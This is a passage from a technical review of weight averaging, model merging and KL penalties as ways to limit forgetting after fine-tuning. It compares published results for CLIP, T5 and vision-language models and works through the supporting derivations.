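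Lin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a three-class problem. Each model uses two reliable features and three spurious ones, with no overlap between models. Under distribution shift, each spurious feature points to a random class with probability p. At p = 1, counting the cases and splitting ties evenly gives an error rate of 5/27, or 18.5%, for each model and 35/729, or 4.8%, for their average. Lin and colleagues state a lower rate for the single models, p³/9 where this count gives 5p³/27, but the average has the lower error rate either way. A single model fails when all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class, while the average usually fails only when at least five of its six do.

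The theory also offers a reason why averaging weights sometimes beats averaging outputs under distribution shift, as it did for the 72 CLIP models described earlier. In the theoretical model, a feature selector multiplies an output layer, so a feature that both averaged models use counts twice in each factor and four times in the product, but only twice when the outputs are averaged. Weight averaging thus favours shared features, which helps if they are reliable and hurts if they are spurious.

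The evidence for this account is suggestive. Lin and colleagues built a digit dataset with 32 coloured patches that predicted the digit in training but became unreliable in testing. At a moderate shift, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs, not their weights, gave 78.6%. A mix can also correctly classify images that both of its ingredients get wrong, but this doesn't prove that spurious features are involved. It can happen with any two models that each rank the correct class second, behind different wrong classes.

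They found that on ImageNet-A, the fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 was right 37% of the time with an average confidence above 70%, whereas the pre-trained model's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. A fully fine-tuned model can therefore pull the mix toward its mistakes, which complicates the earlier explanation. The finding doesn't contradict the gaps that Wortsman and colleagues measured, because those gaps compare two models' scores with each other and come from models with only the output layer retrained.

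To reduce this overconfidence, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below one, and Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Mixing the resulting model with the pre-trained one gave 64.9% accuracy under shift, against 63.0% for ordinary WiSE-FT, and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (81.6% against 81.7%). The new fine-tuned model was 2.8 points better under shift even before mixing, which could account for the gain. However, dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before mixing worked nearly as well, so confidence appears to matter.

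### Averaging several fine-tuned versions

Wortsman and colleagues (2022) proposed a related method, model soups, which averages the weights of several models fine-tuned on the same task and leaves out θ₀. Developers usually train many versions with different settings and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. Among the 72 CLIP models in the main experiment, the best on ImageNet beat the runner-up by 0.5 points on ImageNet and by 4.0 points under distribution shift, so choosing a model by validation accuracy leaves its accuracy under shift largely to chance.

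A uniform soup averages every model, while a greedy soup adds only those that do not lower validation accuracy. The greedy soup starts with the best single model, so its validation accuracy can never be lower than that model's. With ViT-G/14, a much larger network pre-trained on JFT, the greedy soup raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.78% for the best single model to 90.94%, and accuracy under distribution shift from 84.68% to 85.02%. Both measures improved, though by far less than when mixing CLIP with θ₀.

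To see why soups work, Wortsman and colleagues plotted error over the plane through θ₀ and two fine-tuned models. The plots were bowl-shaped for both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and none of the three models was at the bottom. Across many pairs, averaging helped more when the two task vectors were closer to a right angle. The average of two equally long vectors at a right angle is 71% as far from θ₀ as either fine-tuned model, so a soup is closer to the pre-trained model even though that model is not part of the average. Being closer to it may explain some of the soup's advantage under shift.

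Averaging weights fails when the models' weights are too far apart. When two models were fine-tuned with high learning rates, averaging their outputs did better than averaging their weights. Moderate learning rates gave better results with either method. This agrees with what Ramé and colleagues found for very different training settings.

### Choosing the mixing coefficient

Published results for the "optimal α" overstate the method's performance. Wortsman and colleagues (2021) chose α separately for each column of their tables, using that column's test data, so a single model may not achieve all the numbers in a row. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the target data. For the two CLIP models, mean accuracy under shift is 0.5 points lower with this choice than with the best α, and accuracy on any one set is at most 2.4 points lower. BASIC-L loses 1.6 points under shift, and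 ALIGN loses 2.0 points on ImageNet. The recommendation came from results on these test sets, although the six further shifts they tried give it some independent support.

Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, choose a mix on one set of data and test it on another. They start from CLIP ViT-B/32 and two versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. The first candidates are the two fine-tuned models and their average. The search moves each candidate 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the way toward θ₀, or as far in the opposite direction, and keeps a move if it raises validation accuracy. It then adds the average of the three updated candidates and repeats the procedure with moves of 1 to 4%. All the candidates lie in the plane through the three original models, so the search largely amounts to tuning α.

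Buades and Lisani guided the search with either a small part of ImageNet's training set or 20% of one shifted set, and tested on the rest. They compared their results with those of Model Stock, an earlier method that averages the fine-tuned models and moves each layer toward θ₀ by an amount computed from the geometry of the weights.

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of ImageNet-A, -R and Sketch |
|---|---|---|
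| Pre-trained | 63.3% | 47.2% |
| Fine-tuned (two versions) | 78.2%, 78.4% | 41.3%, 41.9% |
| Average of the two | 79.0% | 43.6% |
| Model Stock | 79.7% | 48.9% |
| Search guided by ImageNet | 79.5% | 47.5% |
| Search guided by ImageNet-A | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Search guided by ImageNet-R | 71.3% | 51.4% |
| Search guided by ImageNet Sketch | 77.2% | 51.9% |

When guided by any of the shifted sets, the search gained about 8 points over the plain average under shift but lost 2 to 8 points on ImageNet. The gain extended to shifted sets that had not guided the search. When guided by ImageNet, the search did worse on both measures than Model Stock, which needs no search. The gain therefore seems to come more from the shifted validation data than from the search procedure.

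The comparison doesn't include an even mix of θ₀ and a fine-tuned model, which would show whether the search improves on WiSE-FT. In the 2021 experiments with CLIP ViT-B/16, a closely related network, an even mix scored 12 points higher than the fine-tuned model on the same three shifted sets and 0.4 points higher on ImageNet. The best model from the search scored 10 points higher than its better fine-tuned ingredient on the shifted sets, but 1.2 points lower on ImageNet. The networks and training runs differ, but these results don't suggest that the search beats a fixed α of one half.

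### Same categories, different pictures

The shifted ImageNet sets all use ImageNet categories. They measure how well a model recognizes a lemon in a sketch or a sculpture, but a model could lose the ability to read traffic signs without any change in these scores. The design therefore tests robustness on the fine-tuning task, not whether mixing recovers other abilities.

The shared categories probably also make the results more favourable, because with them the first step from θ₀ toward θ₁ can improve accuracy on the other data too. For an ability unrelated to those categories, θ₀ may be the best point on the line, in which case a mix can recover only part of what fine-tuning lost.

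## Experiments that merge several tasks and test on tasks left out

Experiments that merge several tasks can test on tasks that none of the merged models learned, which is a harder test than the shifted ImageNet sets. In one large comparison, averaging eight fine-tuned copies of a small CLIP model kept about two fifths of their gains on their own tasks and barely lowered accuracy on thirteen other tasks. Larger coefficients kept half of the gains but lowered accuracy on the other tasks by ten points. Resetting some layers to their pre-trained weights reversed most of that loss.

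### The standard test

Most experiments use the eight image tasks on which Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP. The tasks cover car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and two collections of aerial or satellite images. Researchers fine-tune one copy of CLIP per task, merge the copies and test the merged model on all eight tasks. CLIP builds its output layer from captions, so researchers can also test the merged model on any other classification task without training it further.

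Many studies don't test on tasks left out of the merge. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) describes the usual measure of success as the highest average accuracy over the merged tasks. Studies often report this as normalized accuracy, which divides the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of a specialist model fine-tuned on that task. The pre-trained model can already score well on this measure. If it averages 48.0% and the specialists average 90.5%, its normalized accuracy is roughly 53% before any fine-tuning.

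Ilharco and colleagues reached an average normalized accuracy of 98.9% when they added pairs of task vectors, and 91.2% with their best model when they added all eight. Adding every vector at full strength would give 100% if the vectors did not interfere with each other. They also merged every possible subset of the eight tasks and found that average accuracy rose with the size of the subset. That average includes the tasks left out of each merge, so it could rise even if accuracy on those tasks fell, as long as the merged tasks gained more.

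"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" includes an experiment on a task left out of the training. It builds a vector for judging whether Yelp reviews are positive without using any labelled Yelp reviews. The method starts with the task vector for the same judgement on Amazon reviews, adds a vector from language modelling on Yelp text and subtracts one from language modelling on Amazon text. With the smallest version of T5, a Google language model, this gave 89.9% accuracy on Yelp, against 88.6% for a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and 91.1% for one fine-tuned on labelled Yelp reviews. Across three sizes of T5 and transfer in both directions between Amazon and Yelp, the method closed between a fifth and four fifths of the accuracy gap between fine-tuning on the other site's reviews and fine-tuning on the target site's.

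### Thirteen tasks that no ingredient saw

In *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) merged the eight specialists using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and AdaMerging. They tested the merged models on thirteen other image tasks, including ImageNet, flowers, food, pets and facial expressions.

TIES tries to reduce interference by deleting parts of the task vectors. It keeps the largest 20% of the entries in each vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then totals the sizes of the positive and negative changes separately and drops the changes with the sign that has the smaller total. In this experiment, it added the remaining changes to θ₀ with a common coefficient. Suppose three task vectors change a weight by 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6, and all three changes survive the first step. With λ = 0.3 for both methods, task arithmetic changes the weight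 by 0.09. TIES drops the −0.6 and changes the weight by 0.27, which suits the first two tasks but not the third.

AdaMerging keeps whole task vectors and learns coefficients that make the merged model's predictions more confident on unlabelled test images from the merged tasks. One version learns a coefficient for each task, and another learns one for each task in each layer. The other methods in the table don't use test images, so AdaMerging has an advantage on the merged tasks.

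Each cell below gives accuracy on the eight merged tasks, then on the thirteen left out. For the specialists, the first number is each model's accuracy on its own task and the second is the average over all eight models. "Pruned" is Zhang and colleagues' layer-resetting method.

| Method | ViT-B/32 (%) | Pruned (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) | Pruned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.0 / 61.5 | – | 64.5 / 66.4 | – |
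| Specialists | 90.5 / 49.7 | – | 94.2 / 64.3 | – |
| Plain average | 65.8 / 61.3 | – | 79.6 / 67.7 | – |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.3 | 69.1 / 51.3 | 72.8 / 60.9 | 84.5 / 66.3 | 85.6 / 67.9 |
| TIES | 72.9 / 58.0 | 72.7 / 61.3 | 86.0 / 66.7 | 86.9 / 67.7 |
| AdaMerging, by task | 71.1 / 53.2 | 75.4 / 56.5 | 84.3 / 63.9 | 89.0 / 64.5 |
| AdaMerging, by task and layer | 80.1 / 57.7 | 77.3 / 61.7 | 90.8 / 66.0 | 89.8 / 68.4 |

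For the smaller network, ViT-B/32, no unpruned merge matched the pre-trained model on the left-out tasks. Task arithmetic did worst, and its ImageNet accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 61.6% for the plain average. The larger network lost much less from fine-tuning, and its plain average beat the pre-trained model by 1.3 points.

Two datasets make the thirteen-task average harder to interpret. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the plain average of the weights raised the smaller network's accuracy from 17.2% to 28.8%, probably because two of the merged tasks involve reading digits. Without EMNIST, its mean accuracy would be about one point below the pre-trained model's instead of 0.2 points. On KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters in ten classes, every version of the smaller network scored below 10%, which is no better than guessing, so there was no ability to lose.

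### Resetting layers to their pre-trained weights

The pruning method, LwPTV (layer-wise pruning of task vectors), decides which layers to leave unchanged in the merged model. It needs only the task vectors:

1. In each layer, compute the average of the eight task vectors.
2. For each task, take the absolute difference between its vector and that average at every weight in the layer. The mean of these differences is the layer's saliency score for the task.
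3. For each task, mark the 70% of layers with the lowest scores.
4. Reset a layer to its pre-trained weights only if all eight tasks have marked it. This rule is the shared mask.
5. In the remaining layers, add the task vectors as usual.

Suppose each weight in the earlier two-weight example is a separate layer. The task vectors (4, 2) and (−2, 4) have the average (1, 3), so the first layer scores 3 for both tasks and the second scores 1. Resetting the lower-scoring layer turns the vectors into (4, 0) and (−2, 0). This undoes the change to the second weight, which moved in the same direction for both tasks, and keeps the change to the first, which moved in opposite directions.

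Zhang and colleagues argue that a change shared by all tasks carries little information about any of them. In support, they show that in a one-layer transformer, neurons that learn a task's distinguishing pattern vary more between tasks than neurons that don't. But a change that helps with every task would also get a low score. So would a layer whose weights hardly changed, because the score depends on the size of the changes as well as on how much they differ between tasks.

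The shared mask protects layers that matter to only one task. With a separate mask for each task, task arithmetic on ViT-B/32 scored 69.9% on the merged tasks and 61.8% on the tasks left out. The shared mask raised the score on the merged tasks to 72.8% but lowered it on the tasks left out to 60.9%.

### Better layers or a shorter move?

Resetting layers also brings the merged model closer to θ₀, which could improve accuracy on left-out tasks whichever layers are reset. Zhang and colleagues don't include a control at the same distance from θ₀, but one of their baselines is a rough substitute. They mixed each specialist evenly with θ₀, as WiSE-FT does, before applying task arithmetic. This halves every task vector, which is the same as halving the coefficient in ordinary task arithmetic. The baseline scored 70.5% on the merged tasks and 55.4% on the left-out tasks.

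The report of this baseline doesn't give the coefficient, but it was probably 0.25 after halving. A parabola through the ViT-B/32 accuracies at coefficients 0, 0.125 and 0.3 predicts 70.7% and 55.3% at 0.25, very close to the measured pair. If so, the curves show what a shorter move alone could achieve:

| ViT-B/32 model | Merged tasks | Left-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned task arithmetic, measured | 72.8% | 60.9% |
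| Unpruned, same accuracy on left-out tasks (λ ≈ 0.14), estimated | 67.0% | 60.9% |
| Unpruned, about the same distance from θ₀ (λ ≈ 0.22), estimated | 70.7% | 57.3% |

The distance in the last row is a rough estimate. Pruning reduced storage for the combined task vector from 433 to 227 megabytes, so about half of the weights still differ from θ₀. If the changes that were kept are typically as large as those that were removed, the pruned model is 0.72 times as far from θ₀ as the unpruned one. These estimates suggest that, at least for this network, pruning does more than bring the model closer to θ₀.

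With AdaMerging, by contrast, three of the four points gained on left-out tasks came from scaling down the change to the weights. Pruning alone, with coefficients learned separately for each layer, raised ViT-B/32 accuracy on those tasks only from 57.7% to 58.7%, because AdaMerging compensated with larger coefficients in the remaining layers. Zhang and colleagues then multiplied all the coefficients by 0.7, which raised accuracy on left-out tasks to 61.7% but lowered accuracy on the merged tasks from 79.8% to 77.3%. The obvious next test is to apply the same factor to AdaMerging without pruning.

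It is also unclear why the saliency score picks good layers. When Zhang and colleagues ranked layers by the mean absolute size of their changes instead, accuracy on the merged tasks fell to 51.9%, barely above the pre-trained model. This is surprising because, if eight vectors in a layer have equal length and are at right angles, subtracting their average reduces each squared length by only an eighth, so the two rankings should be similar. The vectors may overlap much more in some layers than in others. A random mask did no better, at 49.1%, but it probably removed far more of the change than LwPTV did, so the result doesn't settle the question. The plain average keeps only an eighth of each vector and still scored 65.8%.

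### Text tasks with little to recover

With T5-large, Zhang and colleagues merged specialists for seven text tasks, such as answering science questions, and tested on eight others. Average accuracy on the left-out tasks was 40.6% for the pre-trained model, 41.8% for the specialists, 41.5% for the plain average and 43.9% for task arithmetic. Fine-tuning hadn't lowered accuracy on these tasks, and merging the fine-tuned weights with task arithmetic improved it.

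However, the gain came from only two of the eight tasks, on which task arithmetic improved by 16 and 18 points. Its average over the other six was slightly below the pre-trained model's. Pruning raised the average over all eight to 46.6%, but in this experiment Zhang and colleagues pruned individual weights instead of whole layers. They suggest that removing a whole layer would disrupt the dependencies between words.

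### Training on separate groups of data

In all the experiments so far, each ingredient learned one task. In the work of Choi and Kim, each learned one group of datasets from a larger mixture, which allows a direct comparison with joint training on the whole mixture. For four merged copies of their 3-billion-weight vision-language model, the results were:

| Passes through the data | Distance from θ₀: joint | Merged | Training loss: joint | Merged |
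|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.73 | 5.65 | 0.709 | 1.198 |
| 1 | 19.73 | 7.50 | 0.560 | 1.172 |
| 2 | 28.15 | 10.11 | 0.370 | 1.167 |
| 6 | 34.61 | 11.87 | 0.064 | 1.330 |

The merged model was closer to θ₀ after six passes than the jointly trained model was after half a pass. It fitted the training mixture much worse at every stage, but after one pass it averaged 55.7 on eight outside benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for the jointly trained model and 53.7 for the starting model.

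Choi and Kim attribute this partly to the shorter distance, which lowers the complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound. But moving less did not help joint training. After half a pass, the jointly trained model averaged 52.7, below the starting model. Averaging two, four or eight models trained on random groups didn't help much either, giving 54.6, 54.4 and 54.5. Those averages were presumably close to θ₀ too, although Choi and Kim don't give their distances. A more direct control would mix the jointly trained model with θ₀. After one pass, α = 0.38 would put the mix as far from θ₀ as the merged model, but their baselines don't include this mix.

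Grouping the data by conflicting gradients did better, at 55.2, 55.7 and 57.0 for two, four and eight groups. This advantage did not appear in a text-only model of similar size, where four conflict-based groups averaged 58.4, and four random groups and two passes of joint training both gave 58.3.

A larger model shows the trade-off more clearly. In a single run, Choi and Kim trained a 7-billion-weight model from a stronger starting point on 1.6 million examples:

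| Benchmark | Start | Joint training | Four groups, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Wild (open-ended answers about images) | 67.1 | 50.2 | 66.2 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 72.4 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 39.4 | 49.7 | 43.0 |
| Mean of eight benchmarks | 58.9 | 60.9 | 61.5 |

Joint training lowered scores on open-ended answers and raised them on reading text and mathematics. The merged model avoided 95% of the fall and kept 95% of the gain in reading text, but it kept only 35% of the gain in mathematics. The average over eight benchmarks does not show this difference, and a user who cares about mathematics would prefer joint training.

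The best merging method also depends on the models being merged. On the CLIP specialists, TIES beat plain averaging by 6 to 7 points on the merged tasks. Choi and Kim merged four 7-billion-weight copies trained from a weaker starting model, which had scored 47.7. The merged model's mean score was 50.4 with TIES and 55.5 with a weighted average. They suggest that each copy had learned things the others lacked, so deleting entries removed useful changes. They ran TIES with its default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

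### Ingredients that break a merge

The standard CLIP specialists are unusually easy to merge because they were trained with the same settings. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) changed these settings in two ways that barely affected the specialists' own accuracy.

To create unequal task vectors, they raised the learning rate tenfold for one task, which made its vector five to seven times longer. They repeated this for each of the eight tasks and averaged the results. To create less confident fine-tuned models, they used label smoothing for all eight tasks. The table gives average accuracy on the merged tasks with ViT-B/32. The last three rows are newer methods for reducing interference.

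| Merging method | Standard settings | One long vector | Repaired | Low confidence | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| TIES | 74.0% | 59.1% | 73.1% | 54.5% | 68.7% |
| TSVM | 83.3% | 72.2% | 82.9% | 60.7% | 81.5% |
| Iso-CTS | 81.0% | 78.1% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 69.0% |
| WUDI-Merging | 85.5% | 49.2% | 84.4% | 38.0% | 73.8% |

The pre-trained model scored 47.3% without any merging. WUDI-Merging was the best method in this table on the standard test, but it did little better than the pre-trained model when one vector was long, and worse when confidence was low. A ranking on the standard test is therefore a poor guide to which method will work on models downloaded from different sources.

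Interference explains the harm from a long vector better than the geometric argument Yoshida and colleagues give. When two vectors are at right angles and one is six times longer, the cosine similarity between their sum and the shorter vector is only 0.16, but the sum still contains the shorter vector at full size. In a linear model, the long vector harms the other task only if it also changes the outputs on that task's data. Making a vector six times longer multiplies its squared effect on another task's loss by 36. TIES probably does badly because the long vector usually determines the sign where the vectors conflict, which deletes the other tasks' changes.

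DisTaC repairs this by shrinking the long task vector to the average length of the others. It then trains the shrunken model for 500 steps to match the original specialist's output probabilities on unlabelled images, with a penalty for moving away from the shrunken weights. Shrinking is safer than stretching, since multiplying task vectors by three made all eight models worse on their own tasks than the pre-trained model. The quadratic formula predicts such a failure, because the share of the gain kept, 2λ − λ², is negative when λ is above 2.

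To raise a specialist's confidence, DisTaC trains a copy to match the specialist's probabilities after dividing the copy's scores by ten. The copy must therefore produce much larger scores, which makes it far more confident when its scores are not divided. This helped every method in the table except Iso-CTS. It probably helps because merging disturbs the scores, and a larger gap between the top two answers' scores can survive a larger disturbance.

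This seems to contradict the results of Lin and colleagues, who improved accuracy on shifted images by making a fine-tuned model less confident before mixing it with CLIP, but the two experiments mix different kinds of models. CLIP can already do the task, and mixing it with an overconfident fine-tuned model can override its correct predictions. In an eight-task merge, the other models have learned little about the task, so greater confidence can help preserve the fine-tuned model's predictions. Yoshida and colleagues scored their main results only on the merged tasks, so it is still unclear whether merging more confident models reduces accuracy more on other tasks.

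### Predicted and measured shares for eight tasks

The quadratic formulas for K merged tasks predict how much of the specialists' gain a merge keeps and how much of their harm to performance on other data remains. The next table compares these predictions with Zhang and colleagues' results for three sizes of CLIP, using accuracy in place of loss. The lower prediction for harm assumes the task vectors are at right angles where they do harm, and the higher one assumes they coincide there.

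| | Predicted | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average: gain kept | 23% | 42% | 51% | 61% |
| Plain average: harm left | 12.5% to 100% | 2% | none | none |
| λ = 0.3: gain kept | 51% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| λ = 0.3: harm left | 72% to 576% | 86% | 5% | 36% |

The formulas underestimate how well plain averaging works. It kept at least about twice the predicted gain, and it did less harm on the left-out tasks than the formulas predict even if the specialists' weight changes were at right angles to each other. The harm figures for the larger networks are unreliable because their specialists lost only about two points on the left-out tasks. The ViT-B/32 specialists lost 11.8 points, so the comparison is more reliable for that network.

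The formulas also predict 5.8 times as much harm at λ = 0.3 as at λ = 1/8. For ViT-B/32, the loss of accuracy on left-out tasks grew about fiftyfold, from 0.2 to 10.2 points. As with WiSE-FT, the likely cause is that the first step away from θ₀ improves some of the other tasks, here most clearly EMNIST. This improvement hides the harm at small coefficients, but the harm outweighs it at larger ones.

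None of these experiments tests whether the harm left by plain averaging falls as 1/K, as the formulas predict for vectors at right angles. Zhang and colleagues always merged the same eight image models. Choi and Kim varied the number of models, but they split a fixed amount of data among them, so each model also trained on fewer examples as the number grew. Merging every subset of the eight CLIP specialists by plain averaging, and scoring each merged model only on tasks outside its subset, would test the prediction without new training.

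## KL penalties toward the pre-trained model: derivations and experiments

Merging undoes forgetting after fine-tuning, while a KL penalty is meant to prevent it during fine-tuning by penalizing output probabilities that differ from the pre-trained model's. The two methods produce the same weights in one special case, but in general they differ. The penalty's main weakness is that it constrains the model only on the inputs used to compute it. Penalties nearly removed forgetting in one study of language models, helped unevenly in a second, and had no useful setting in a third.

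### The objective and its small-step form

Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to answer y on input x, and π₀ for the probabilities of the pre-trained model. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty minimizes

L(θ) + β · KL(π_θ‖π₀),

where L is the ordinary loss on the fine-tuning task, the KL divergence is an average over some set of inputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual choice of inputs is the fine-tuning data.

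At θ₀ the divergence is zero, which is its lowest possible value, so its slope there is also zero and the first term that matters is quadratic. Suppose a small change τ in the weights changes the probability of each answer y by a fraction δ_y. The probabilities still sum to one, so the average of δ_y under π₀ is zero, and

KL(π_θ‖π₀) = Σ_y π₀(y)(1 + δ_y) ln(1 + δ_y) ≈ ½ Σ_y π₀(y) δ_y².

To first order, δ_y is τ·∇ln π₀(y). Substituting this and averaging over inputs gives

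KL(π_θ‖π₀) ≈ ½τᵀFτ.

F is the Fisher matrix, the average of ∇ln π₀(y) ∇ln π₀(y)ᵀ over the inputs and over answers drawn from π₀. In the notation used for Hessians, the right side is ½‖τ‖²_F. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π_θ), has the same form for small steps.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, interpret the penalty as a prior belief about the weights. The belief is a bell curve centred on θ₀, and it is narrowest in the directions that change the outputs most. (Their expansion of the divergence lacks the factor of ½, though it reappears in the prior.)

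The approximation is accurate only for small changes. Suppose π₀ gives each answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of ½, and let z be the difference between the fine-tuned model's scores for yes and no.

| z | Probability of yes | ½τᵀFτ | KL(π_θ‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π_θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.434 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 3.1 | 0.653 | 1.81 |
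| 10 | 0.99995 | 12.5 | 0.693 | 4.31 |

The usual penalty, KL(π_θ‖π₀), is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693 on this question, so it flattens out as z grows. Its slope in z falls from 0.20 at z = 1 to 0.0005 at z = 10, which means it barely pulls a model that is already certain back toward π₀. The slope of KL(π₀‖π_θ) instead rises toward ½.

### When the penalty amounts to a mix

Suppose the task loss is quadratic, with Hessian H and its minimum at θ₁ = θ₀ + τ. For a change u from θ₀, the penalized objective in its small-step form is, up to a constant,

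½(u − τ)ᵀH(u − τ) + ½β uᵀFu.

Setting the gradient to zero gives H(u − τ) + βFu = 0, so the penalized solution is

θ₀ + (H + βF)⁻¹Hτ.

If F equals H, the matrices cancel and the change is τ/(1 + β), so the result is the mix of θ₀ and θ₁ with α = 1/(1 + β). Setting β = 1 gives the even mix, while β = 0.1 gives α = 0.91, which under the earlier quadratic assumptions keeps 99% of the ID gain and 83% of the OOD harm.

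For cross-entropy, F and H are close to equal if the penalty uses the fine-tuning inputs and the scores are linear in the weights, because both then measure the variance of the scores' derivatives. The match is approximate at best, since F weights the answers by the pre-trained model's probabilities and H by the fine-tuned model's.

When the two matrices differ, the penalty shrinks some directions of the task vector more than others. If the task loss has curvature h in some direction, the KL divergence has curvature f, and the directions don't interact, the penalized solution keeps a fraction h/(h + βf) of the task vector in that direction. (An L2 penalty treats f as equal in every direction.) Where f is zero, the penalty does not shrink the task vector. But f depends only on the inputs used for the penalty, so changes in those directions can still affect the model's outputs on other inputs.

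A two-weight example shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Let τ = (1, 1). The task loss has curvature 10 in the first weight and 1 in the second, and the OOD loss, with its minimum at θ₀, has curvature 1 and 10. With β = 1:

| Inputs for the KL penalty | Share of τ kept in each weight | ID gain given up | OOD harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data (F = H) | 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% |
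| OOD data (F = OOD curvature) | 91%, 9% | 8% | 8% |

The first row is the even mix. The second does better than any mix can. Whenever F is the curvature of the OOD loss, the penalized objective is the ID loss plus β times the OOD harm, so no other weights can have both a lower ID loss and less OOD harm than its minimizer. A developer who knows which ability to protect, and has inputs that exercise it, can in principle beat weight averaging. With only the fine-tuning data, the penalty may just reproduce the effect of weight averaging, and each new value of β requires another training run.

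### The KL divergence of a merged model

Merging models that each stayed close to π₀ should give a model that is also close to it. Whether the Jensen bound guarantees this depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

KL(π₀‖π_θ) is convex in the fine-tuned model's scores, so if the scores are linear in the weights, it is also convex in the weights. The merged model's divergence is then at most the weighted average of the divergences of the models being merged. When a fine-tuned model is merged with θ₀, whose divergence is zero, the merged model's divergence is at most α times the fine-tuned model's.

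KL(π_θ‖π₀) has no such guarantee because it isn't convex in the scores. On the yes-or-no question it never exceeds 0.693, and a convex function that is bounded above along an entire line must be constant on that line. For example, if one fine-tuned model has a score gap of 0, the same as the pre-trained model, and another has a gap of 10, then with linear scores their even average has a gap of 5. The averaged model's KL is about 0.65, which is higher than the two models' mean KL of about 0.35.

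| | KL(π_θ‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π_θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient with gap 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ingredient with gap 10 | 0.693 | 4.31 |
| Average of the two | 0.346 | 2.15 |
| Merged model, gap 5 | 0.653 | 1.81 |

By the usual measure, the merged model's divergence from π₀ is nearly twice the average for its component models and only 6% lower than the fine-tuned model's. The bound does hold by the other measure, which puts the merged model's divergence 58% below the fine-tuned model's.

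The usual KL direction is convex for small changes. On this question, it is convex while the probability of yes is between 0.18 and 0.82, so the bound holds for any ingredients whose probabilities fall in that range. In the small-step form, both directions become ½‖τ‖²_F, which is convex, and the earlier formulas for quadratic OOD harm apply.

Averaging output probabilities instead of weights satisfies the bound for any network and for both directions of the KL divergence, because the divergence is convex in the probabilities. In the example, the averaged probability of "yes" is 0.75, and KL(π_θ‖π₀) is 0.13.

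For networks with non-linear outputs, averaging can increase the KL divergence from the pre-trained model in either direction. The earlier yes-or-no network that multiplies its two weights gives the same answer with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If (1, 1) is the pre-trained model, both ingredients have zero divergence from it, but their average, (0, 0), has a divergence of 0.11 in one direction and 0.12 in the other.

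### From the training inputs to other data

A small KL divergence limits forgetting if the training inputs cover the OOD inputs. The argument does not assume convexity and applies to any model, merged or not.

Count accuracy as the probability that an answer drawn from the model is correct. On a single input, this probability can differ between π_θ and π₀ by at most the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Pinsker's inequality puts the total variation at no more than √(KL/2), in either direction. Averaging over the OOD inputs, and using the fact that the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, gives

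change in OOD accuracy ≤ √(mean KL on the OOD inputs / 2).

The remaining step connects the OOD inputs to the training inputs. Let ε be the mean KL divergence on the training inputs, and let W be the largest factor by which any input is more common in the OOD data than in the training data. The mean divergence on the OOD data is then at most Wε, so

change in OOD accuracy ≤ √(Wε/2).

With ε = 0.02 the limits are:

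| W | Largest possible change in OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.71 |
| 100 or more | no limit |

W would be 50 if the OOD data consisted entirely of a kind of input that makes up 2% of the training data. The divergence could be 1 on those inputs and zero on the rest, and its average over the training data would be only 0.02. If the training data lack some kind of OOD input, W is infinite and the bound gives no information. Forgetting usually involves such inputs. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model on medical questions usually doesn't include programming problems.

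Two further limitations matter for language models. First, most benchmarks measure accuracy on the model's top answer, and moving the probability of the correct answer from 0.51 to 0.49 turns a right answer into a wrong one with a KL divergence of only 0.0008. Second, the divergence for a whole answer adds up over its tokens, so 0.02 per token becomes 2 over a hundred tokens, and the limit is then useless even at W = 1.

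Mixing with θ₀ tightens the guarantee only modestly in the worst case. With linear outputs and KL(π₀‖π_θ), an even mix at least halves ε, which reduces the limit to at most 0.71 times its original value. For small steps, the divergence is proportional to α², so the limit is proportional to α.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting anyway. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers written in advance, with reinforcement learning, which samples the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, on mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on a new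 task, reinforcement learning had lost much less on the benchmarks. It used no KL penalty, although Riemer and colleagues later attributed part of the advantage to one.

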